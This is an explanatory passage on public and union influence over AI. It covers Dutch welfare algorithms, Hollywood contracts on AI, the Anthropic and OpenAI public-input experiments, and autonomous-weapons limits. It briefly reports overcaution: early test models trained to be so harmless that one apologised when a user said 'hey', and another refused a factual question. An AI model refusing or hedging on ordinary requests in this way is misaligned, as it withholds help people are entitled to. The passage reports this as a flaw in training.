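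This fixes part of what the court criticised in SyRI, because people who lose a benefit can find out that a risk model started the process. But if an investigator checks a current recipient, finds nothing and makes no decision, the rule does not require anyone to mention the algorithm. People who were wrongly flagged may therefore never learn that a model was involved, even though they could best testify to its mistakes.

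The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will add a duty to inform people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

The government also encourages agencies to publish their models in the Algorithm Register, though they may withhold indicators that fraudsters could exploit. The state gave the same reason for keeping SyRI secret. Publication is useful only if the entries are accurate. The entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still states that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do, and it omits the pilot's results.

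Dutch experts disagree about whether governments should use such models. Algorithm Audit, the non-profit that also took part in the European standards committee, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International wants the public sector to stop using AI for such decisions. In April 2026 the researcher Hilde Weerts said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. She found it difficult to say whether governments should therefore stop using them to detect fraud, and suggested that it might be better to focus on preventing fraud.

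## Film and television unions' contracts on AI

Writers and actors have leverage because they can withhold their work. Amsterdam's Participation Council had none, so the city could go ahead with Smart Check despite the council's objections. A Dutch union federation joined the lawsuit against SyRI, and ETUC comments on draft European standards, but unions' main method is collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates one contract for everyone who does a certain kind of work at the companies that sign it. Such contracts have limited the use of AI in American film and television since 2023.

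Two unions negotiated most of the film and television contract terms on AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which has a western and an eastern branch, represents screenwriters. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors and other media professionals, according to *La IA divide a Hollywood* (Montañez Romero, 2026). Both negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services.

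### How a union contract becomes binding

At meetings before the 2026 talks, SAG-AFTRA's members put forward "a very long list of proposals", according to the union magazine's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). A committee then negotiated with the studios. Their agreement went to the union's national board and then to the members, who could have voted it down.

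If talks fail, union members can strike, which hurts both sides. In 2023 the writers stopped work for 148 days and the actors for nearly four months. Studios ran short of scripts and could not film with union actors. Writers lost income, and some lost their health insurance because they no longer earned the yearly minimum to qualify. WGA (2023) valued the writers' original demands at $429 million a year, the studios' last offer before the strike at $86 million and the final contract at $233 million. The contract was worth $147 million a year more than that offer but was still closer to it than to the demands.

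When a union thinks a company has broken the contract, it sends a written claim. If the two sides cannot settle, an arbitrator, or private judge, decides. The writers' contract lists the arbitrators both sides accept. If an employer changes working conditions without bargaining, the union can also file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency. Like Robert Williams's lawyers in Detroit, unions can enforce their limits without persuading a regulator to act.

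### The writers' contract of 2023

On AI, the writers asked for three things. The studios rejected all of them at first and offered yearly meetings about new technology.

| Writers' demand, May 2023 | Contract, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI may not write or rewrite scripts | AI output does not count as a script, but studios may produce it |
| AI output may not serve as source material | Agreed |
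| Nobody may train AI on members' scripts | Left open; both sides keep their legal rights |

The terms are in Article 72 of the contract, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories that earn writers pay and credit.
- A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated text to work from must say where it came from. The text does not lower the writer's pay or count as source material for the credits, as a novel would. Nor can it cost the writer "separated rights", which include payments for sequels.
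- A studio may not make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write. It may require programs that do not write, such as a plagiarism checker.
- A writer may use AI if the studio consents, and the result still counts as the writer's own work.
- Each studio must meet the WGA at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how it uses AI and how it plans to.
- Writers may still argue that training AI on their scripts violates rights they have kept.

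A board member of the WGA's western branch told LAist that AI-generated work "does not stand on its own" and so cannot be adapted like a book. In practice, Article 72 prevents studios from paying writers less because AI produced the first draft. Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, a studio could generate a poor first draft in minutes, pay a writer $40,000 to repair it and save $60,000. Under the contract, the studio may still generate the draft, but it owes the writer the full $100,000, plus a supplement for working without assigned material.

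This protection works only if the studio hires a writer after using AI. In its summary for members, the WGA wrote that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", but Article 72 does not expressly forbid a studio to buy a script from a writer and have a program revise it. In that case, nobody earns a rewrite fee.

The contract's staffing rules close some of this gap for television. Most series must now employ a minimum of three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes. Because AI is not a writer under Article 72, studios cannot count it towards that minimum. This requirement may protect more jobs from AI than some of the clauses that mention AI. Before the strike, the studios had refused to make a counter-offer on staffing.

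The writers' largest concession was on training AI with their work. They had wanted a ban, but the contract only preserved their right to contest the practice elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reported that the WGA had left the question to the legal system. That was probably realistic, since most of the companies training language models were not part of the negotiations.

### Consent for digital replicas

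Actors worried that studios would use digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice, in scenes the actor never played. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract required the actor's consent for this. According to a guide by SAG-AFTRA, the producer must first give a clear and reasonably specific description of the intended use, and must ask again before using the replica in another project or in a different way. For example, an actor's consent to a replicated fall from a roof doesn't cover a love scene or a sequel. If the studio goes bankrupt, whoever buys its assets also needs the actor's consent.

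An actor therefore has something close to a veto over her own replica. That is more power than most outsiders have in the other cases, though an actor who needs the job may find it hard to refuse.

Consent requirements do not cover synthetic performers, because generative AI creates them without copying any identifiable person. The 2023 contract required producers only to notify the union and bargain over their use. It set no payment and no test for when a producer could use one. Publicity around Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, later made this gap obvious.

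Two contracts in 2025 extended the rules to other work, the first of them to advertising. SAG-AFTRA reported that the advertising contract forbids training AI on performers' data without consent and sets a fee of one and a half times the normal session rate when a replica performs. The contract also removes the economic advantage of using a synthetic performer.

The second was for video games, where companies can easily reuse the voices and movements that actors often supply. *SAG-AFTRA Scores Big Win Against AI in Gaming Industry Battle* (Kim, 2025) reported that 95.04% of those voting approved the contract in July 2025, after an 11-month strike. Game companies must now obtain consent for replicas and disclose how they use them. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike. Without that right, a company could keep producing new dialogue in strikers' voices, which would greatly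 weaken the strike.

### What the writers got in 2026

The writers reached their next deal on 4 April 2026, within weeks of starting talks, a pace that Fortune (2026) contrasted with the contentious negotiations of 2023. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to a WGA (2026) press release.

Hollywood writers' new four-year agreement with the studios keeps the 2023 rules on AI and adds one on training. The writers wanted studios to pay them when their scripts are used to train AI, but the studios refused, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). Instead, a studio must notify the Writers Guild of America if it licenses scripts for AI training, and must meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks.

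Under the contract (WGA, 2026), a studio must give notice only if it licenses scripts to an unaffiliated company, for payment, to train a commercial system open to the public. A studio could train a private tool on its own archive, or let a sister company do so, without sending a notice. The guild would have to ask about such training at one of the regular meetings. The guild's page *Artificial Intelligence* says companies must give notice "including any remuneration for writers", but the contract provides only for a discussion of remuneration, "if any".

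The writers seem to have used their bargaining power on health insurance rather than AI. In its summary of the deal, the WGA calls the health fund a key focus. Fewer jobs and rising medical costs had strained the fund, and the contract should bring in at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Lacking health insurance is a more urgent problem for a writer than having old scripts used to train a chatbot. Unlike campaigners for a ban on face recognition, for example, unions have to trade one demand against another.

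### What the actors got in 2026

SAG-AFTRA's talks lasted from 9 February to 2 May, with a six-week break, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). In June, 91.42% of voters approved the contract. Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that turnout was about 19%. About one in six eligible members therefore voted yes. Turnout may have been low just because members expected the contract to pass.

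The actors moved their 2023 limits much further than the writers did. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the changes:

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a recorded performance | No new consent if the change stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded" | "Scripted" means only a script the actor received by the last day of performing the scene |
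| Replicas the studio did not make itself | Consent required, pay negotiable | At least the daily minimum rate, plus payments for reruns where a live actor would get them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", and possible damages |

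The change to "scripted" closes a loophole. A studio could have rewritten a scene after filming, used a replica to make the actor speak the new lines, and argued that the performance still followed the script. The contract also confirms that a replica made from ordinary film footage has the same protections as one made from a body scan. As in video games, studios may not use a replica during a strike if its use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.

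Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax" on synthetic performers, which would have required producers to pay into a fund whatever a union actor would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that this was a nonstarter, because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical and they avoid making rules for technology without an established use. This is a reasonable position for a studio that doesn't know what it will need, but as with police surveillance tools, a limit is harder to win once the technology is in use.

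The two sides agreed on a procedure under which studios state that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. Studios must also show that it brings this value compared with a replica of a real actor. This matters because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, and the actor it is based on must consent and be paid. A producer must notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the actor's lost pay.

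If a role would have paid $50,000, the producer would always have owed $50,000 under the Tilly Tax and saved nothing on wages. Under the contract, the producer owes nothing if an arbitrator accepts the argument about value, and perhaps much more than $50,000 otherwise. The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, thinks this uncertainty is itself a deterrent. He expects the process to take about a month, a difficult delay for a producer who has already booked a studio and crew. The uncertainty may deter cautious studios, but it is also a risk for the union, which could lose the first case and give every other producer an example to follow.

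The definition of a synthetic performer has another loophole, because it excludes any character that a human voices. A producer could generate a character's face and body, hire one voice actor and argue that the definition does not apply.

Welk reports in *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* that some actors would be satisfied only by an outright ban. TheWrap considered a ban impossible for any union to negotiate. It probably was for SAG-AFTRA, whose members were reluctant to strike again so soon after their last strike.

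Other contracts followed the same pattern. According to the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis, film directors gained an employer-funded training programme and more authority over AI-generated footage (*AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*). In October, SAG-AFTRA's members approved new contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*) that include expanded AI protections (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

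### Few tests so far

The best-known dispute concerns the voice of Darth Vader. James Earl Jones, who played the part for decades, agreed before his death to let a digital version of his voice continue in the role. In 2025 the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader with an AI-generated voice. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the labor board against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games. According to Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025), the union objected that the company had changed the terms of employment without notice or bargaining.

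Jones's consent protected him and his estate, but not the actors who might otherwise have imitated him in the game. Only the union could object on their behalf, and it charged the company with failing to bargain. If the charge succeeded, the company would normally have to negotiate over the voice, but it might still be able to use it.

Three years after the first AI clauses took effect, no arbitrator's decision on them appears to be public. Studios may be obeying the clauses or settling complaints quietly. They may also not yet have done much that the clauses forbid, which would fit what the studio sources told TheWrap about synthetic performers. The lack of public decisions is therefore weak evidence that the limits hold.

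Arbitration can go against the union. In October 2025 the law firm MSK (2025) announced that it had won an arbitration for a studio that reused scenes from a film in its sequel. SAG-AFTRA had argued that the studio needed to negotiate separately with the actors. The case did not involve AI, but it raised a similar question about reusing a performance.

Even people who work with the rules every day are unsure what some of them cover. At a July 2026 meeting, advertisers, agencies and performers' representatives were still working out how to distinguish a digital replica from an older digital effect, according to Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026).

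No study seems to have measured how the clauses have affected employment or pay. This would be hard to measure because the industry has also been shrinking for reasons other than AI. Researchers could not tell from the number of writing jobs alone whether Article 72 had worked.

### What the contracts cannot reach

Studios can object to strict rules on grounds of competition as well as flexibility. Cutting costs is one of their main reasons for being interested in AI, and studios that sign these contracts may have to compete with producers who haven't. If those producers can fill minor roles with synthetic performers at almost no cost, strict rules could eventually leave union members with less work. This argument is stronger in a shrinking industry. But the major studios all sign the same contract, so the rules don't put any of them at a disadvantage against the others.

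AI developers have not signed the unions' contracts, so the WGA cannot take a developer to arbitration for training a model on scripts copied from the internet. In dealing with developers, the unions are in much the same position as any other campaign group. Studios often own the copyright in scripts and can sue, so in December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop the "theft" of writers' work. In October 2026 the WGA and SAG-AFTRA joined other unions in a brief supporting the *New York Times* in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. The WGA also answered the EU's 2024 consultation on general-purpose models.

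The unions have had more success with legislators, and state laws can protect people who have no union contract. According to a SAG-AFTRA timeline, California's governor signed two bills on digital replicas at the union's headquarters in September 2024, and Illinois updated its own law that summer.

The length of the contracts is another limit. The studios asked for four years instead of the usual three, and both unions agreed in return for gains elsewhere, so the AI terms will run until the middle of 2030. Before then, the actors have some way to respond to new technology because they can bargain over each synthetic performer, while the writers have little beyond their meetings and notices.

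Most workers could not obtain even this much. Data labellers, who tag images and grade chatbots' answers to help train models, often freelance through online platforms or work for subcontractors in poorer countries. American labour law does not give independent contractors a right to bargain collectively, and a developer can move the work to another supplier if one group stops. A film studio cannot replace a well-known actor so easily, and the stars' bargaining power also helps the extras under the same contract. Labellers know a good deal about how models go wrong, but they have no colleagues whose absence would stop production.

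## Public input into the rules AI models follow

Data labellers help determine which answers a model learns to give, but they usually apply rules that the developer's staff wrote. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about 1,000 members of the public what such rules should be. The participants could not strike or sue, and the company that invited them decided what to do with their answers.

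### How written rules shape a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to behave as they want. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Outsiders can hardly tell which values guided these thousands of separate choices.

Anthropic's alternative, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. For each training prompt, a grading model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the model being trained learns from these choices. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written list makes it much easier for the public to understand and debate a model's values.

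OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of businesses that build products on its models, then those of users. Nobody outside the company can override the strictest rules, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors. Other rules are defaults that a user can change, such as the tone of an answer.

Many of these rules involve a choice between values. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without moralising. A health charity might want the plan to begin with a warning about cancer. A more intelligent model would not settle the matter, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

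### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic's model Claude followed a constitution that the company's employees had compiled, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. To try another approach, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which tests ways to involve the public in decisions about AI. CIP considered public input crucial if AI was going to affect how people work and communicate on a mass scale.

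For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced many confused or irrelevant statements.

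The sample represented Americans who were already paying attention to AI. It probably left out many people who would encounter AI only when an employer or a welfare office used it on them. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had at least heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of a product is a much weaker test than having discussed the subject in the past month.

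The participants' opinions became a constitution in four steps:

1. **Voting.** On the website Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
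2. **Moderation.** CIP removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to carry out through training. This left 275.
3. **Selection.** The researchers ranked the remaining statements by how well different opinion groups agreed on them. They took the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
4. **Rewriting.** They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for the grading model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

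The result had 75 principles, according to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023), while the company's own constitution had 58.

Moderators removed three-quarters of the statements. Some were gibberish, but the moderators also rejected proposals to keep people with criminal records from using AI and to have AI report illegal activity. These were out of scope because a constitution of this kind only affects how a model answers. Participants who wanted to limit who may use AI, or for what, had no way to do so.

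The researchers also had technical reasons for stopping at 95 ideas. They did not know whether the training would work with a much longer constitution, and they wanted to compare the public's constitution with Anthropic's. These reasons are sensible for an experiment, but they mean that the length of Anthropic's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

### How Polis measures agreement

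Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, instead of simply counting supporters. It does not use their age, income or politics to form the groups. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces each person's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

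For each statement, Polis then estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates:

**Score = the product, over all groups, of (1 + agree votes) / (2 + votes cast)**

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme estimate. If nobody in a group has voted, the estimate is one half. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes the score as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority".

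Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 50 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 50 | Total supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95 | 10 | 105 | 96/102 × 11/52 ≈ 0.20 |
| Second statement | 65 | 33 | 98 | 66/102 × 34/52 ≈ 0.42 |

The first statement has more supporters and would win an ordinary vote. The second scores twice as high because about two-thirds of each group accept it, while most of the smaller group reject the first.

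Neither would have entered the public constitution, where the lowest score among included statements was 0.723. A statement with equal support in two groups needs about 85% in each to reach that score. If one group is unanimous, about 72% of the other must still agree.

This method favors statements that hardly anyone opposes. Under the public constitution, for example, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "as smart as possible". Few people would object to these principles, but it is hard to say what a model should do differently because of them.

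Statements about difficult trade-offs tend to fail. One of Huang and colleagues' starting statements put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups did not agree on them. Leaving them out avoids imposing one side's politics on the other, but a model will still get questions on which these values conflict. The researchers acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

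The researchers found little polarisation in the votes and took this as a hopeful sign that public participation could overcome partisan divides. Participants agreed on a great deal, but they voted on short, general statements, without examples of what a model would do under them. People who all want an AI to be "fair and impartial" may disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is fair.

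The score also protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough subjects to form an opinion group. Suppose 20 of the 150 people in the example have a disability and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.73 and passes if 13 of the objectors belong to the larger group and 7 to the smaller one, but it scores 0.59 and fails if all 20 belong to the smaller group.

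In Collective Constitutional AI, a majority cannot override an opposing opinion group by numbers alone, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* isn't quite right to object that the method involves a kind of majority rule. But the objection does apply to affected communities whose members disagree about most other things, because the software may not put them in the same opinion group. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score for agreement across groups can change considerably depending on how the software draws the groups.

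### What happened when Anthropic trained a model on it

About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on presenting all sides of an issue, and it called for the model to be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically mention. It also focused more on what a model should do, and less on what it should avoid, than Anthropic's did.

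Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The first attempts were unusable, since the models had learned to be so harmless that one answered "hey" with an apology for its earlier harmful responses. After the researchers corrected the balance, Huang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
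| Questions on many academic subjects (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use the Elo rating system from chess, with 500 human comparisons for each pair of models. The difference in helpfulness could easily be chance. The difference in harmlessness is just large enough to be statistically significant and favours Anthropic's constitution, but it is small in practice. A 22-point gap means people would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons.

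The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not give enough information to answer it. Anthropic reported the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance, and called the overall difference clear but small. The public's request for accessibility may explain the result for disability. Anthropic's staff could have written such a principle themselves but had not, so asking outsiders was useful even by the company's own standards.

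When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. On political opinion surveys, the public's model matched the answers of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, slightly less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's wish for impartiality.

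None of these tests measured whether the model followed the 75 principles. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A model cannot learn much about accommodating disabled users from prompts that never raise the subject. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how well a model trained this way follows a particular principle in its constitution.

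The experiment showed that a developer can train a capable model on rules from the public with little or no loss in performance. It gave only weak evidence that the model behaved as the public had voted for it to behave.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general principles. By February 2025 it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that month it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

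Each participant looked at 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For example, one user asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, and a manager asked how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking, without reading the Model Spec.

OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

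There are two reasons to be cautious about reading the 80% figure as strong public approval of OpenAI's rules. If it refers to pairs of answers, as is usual when researchers compare rankings, a random ranking would score about 50%. And the model that applied the rules had already been trained on data about human preferences, as OpenAI points out. When a rule was vague, the model may have relied on that training instead, which would make the rules look more popular than they are.

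OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to its Model Spec. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed things the AI missed, for instance that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants.

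OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives the following decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Clarifies a rule that already allowed general persuasive content, if it did not manipulate particular people or groups |
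| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | Could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits OpenAI's intended policy, but needs more research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified an existing permission. On the other two subjects, many participants wanted the model to do more than OpenAI allowed, but the company kept its limits. OpenAI had said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The public could therefore expect to have the most influence over defaults and the least over the strict rules that no user can change.

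OpenAI had a good argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants ranked four answers to a single request, so they had no reason to think about the combined effect of many requests. A letter written to persuade one undecided voter looks harmless, but a campaign that used the same feature to send a different letter to each of ten million voters might not be. Still, OpenAI could have explained this danger to participants and asked again. If they had still wanted the feature, OpenAI would have learned something important about the public's risk tolerance.

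### The criteria behind people's choices

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to find out why people preferred some answers to others. It analysed criteria that participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). OpenAI had supplied some of the criteria, and participants had added others. After cleaning the data, the team had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, which it published in two versions.

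The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, it includes one criterion against moral or religious commentary and another in favour of explaining the Islamic context. The short version keeps at most four criteria per request, chosen for their high ratings and compatibility, and it omits both criteria about religion. As with Polis, readers who see only the end product will think that people agreed more than they did. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

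Unusual concerns had another disadvantage. Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so only the person who wrote an unusual criterion rated it. The full version's scoring multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. This weighting is statistically reasonable, since one person's opinion is weak evidence of what the public thinks, but 15 other people might have shared the concern if they had seen it.

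The team then tested whether the criteria predicted what people liked. It asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in slightly more than 60% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. When the team combined everyone's rankings for each request, the scores matched about three-quarters of the comparisons. The criteria therefore predict a group's combined preferences fairly well, but an individual's rather poorly.

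Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family generally satisfied two of the four criteria in the short version. This is a weaker result than the 80% agreement in August, though the figures measure different things. In the survey, people could only choose among four answers, and even the best one may lack something they want. With written criteria, they could ask for it. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about homosexuality, one criterion was to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. The standard chat version of GPT-5 did not do this, but the version that reasons before answering did.

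Hitzig and colleagues emphasise that a higher score is not always better, because the criteria contain the participants' own biases and may conflict with safety rules. They also state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. This is a fair description of a research data set, but it also means that OpenAI has not promised to act on any of the criteria.

### The company's power and the case for surveys

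All of this is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Anthropic and OpenAI decided whom to ask, what to ask and how, and what to do with the results. They did not ask whether to build more powerful models, although pollsters have found that many people have views on halting superintelligence.

Neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's survey gave the public a decisive say over a product that people use. Participants' votes largely determined the principles in Anthropic's experiment, but the company used them only for test models. OpenAI's survey concerned the rules for its products, but staff decided which proposals to accept.

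Anthropic's participants may have believed that they were shaping a real product. According to the instructions, their votes would give them a part in "the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and the researchers would use the rules to directly instruct "our AI chatbot's behavior". This was true of the test model, but the instructions also said that the chatbot would be widely used, so the belief would have been reasonable.

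There is still a good case for surveys like these. Taking part in the European standards committee or in drafting the code of practice required expertise, travel money or months of unpaid work. A survey reaches people who would never join a committee or a campaign. It is also harder for an industry to dominate, because companies cannot place their employees in a random sample. Surveys can check whether the public agrees with campaign groups that claim to speak for it.

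A sample of the general public is a poor way to hear from a small community. If one person in 500 has a particular disability, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two people who have it, and both may fail to think of a problem that a disability organisation has known about for years. The organisation can also explain the problem, answer objections and complain if the company ignores it, whereas survey participants have no further role once the survey ends. Amsterdam's Participation Council had little power, but it could meet again and tell the city to stop.

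Surveys and organised groups therefore serve different purposes, and a developer that wanted good advice would use both. The strongest criticism of the surveys so far is that companies can ignore the results, however representative the sample.

Outsiders would also find it hard to run such an exercise without the company's help. Anthropic reported that the training was more complicated than expected, and that the team might not have managed it without working closely with the method's original developers. A city or a union could use Polis, which is open-source, to collect principles, but it would need an AI developer's cooperation to train a leading model on them.

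### Are any current models bound by the public's rules?

No current production model appears to be bound by public input. When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from its experiment, which was about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. So ordinary people did change a widely used system, but Anthropic chose which of the 75 principles to take, and nothing obliges it to keep that one.

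At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI says it has made many changes because of public feedback, which comes through forms, surveys and published criticism. Ideas for changes also come from problems that staff find and from the needs of new products.

OpenAI's models may not fully follow a rule even after the company adopts it. In March 2026 the company acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text. OpenAI found that GPT-4o, an older model, complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures are averages over the whole document, so they do not show how well the models follow the rules that came from the public.

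A company could commit itself more firmly to public input without giving the public a veto over every rule. It could name in advance which rules are open to change, let an independent organisation choose the questions and run the vote, and promise to adopt any proposal above a stated level of support or publish its reasons for refusing. In 2025, OpenAI gave reasons for its main refusals, which allowed people to dispute them. The promise would be stronger in a contract with the independent organisation, which could then enforce it.

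## The campaign for limits on autonomous weapons

People who want limits on autonomous weapons have to persuade governments, whereas an AI developer can adopt the public's rules for its own model without asking anyone else. In the main forum for such limits, any one of 128 countries can block a decision. The EU AI Act does not limit these weapons because it exempts military systems. Humanitarian and campaign groups have still shaped some of the wording that governments are discussing, though none of it is binding yet.

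The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is an independent humanitarian organisation that works to protect people in armed conflict and promotes the laws of war. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors trigger a strike when something matches a "target profile", such as the shape of a tank or the heat of its engine. The user does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

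An autonomous weapon does not need AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, because they explode when someone steps on them. The ICRC's definition excludes a drone that steers itself to a target a person has picked, and software that recommends targets to an officer. The ICRC's proposed limits would therefore not cover an AI system that suggests hundreds of targets a day, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each.

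### The Red Cross proposal of 2021

In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments to adopt binding rules. It wanted them to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon completely:

- **Unpredictable weapons**, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- **Weapons used against people**, whether soldiers or civilians.

It proposed four kinds of limit for the rest:

- **Type of target**, for example only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships.
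- **Duration, area and scale** of use.
- **Situation of use**, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Human supervision**, so that someone can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

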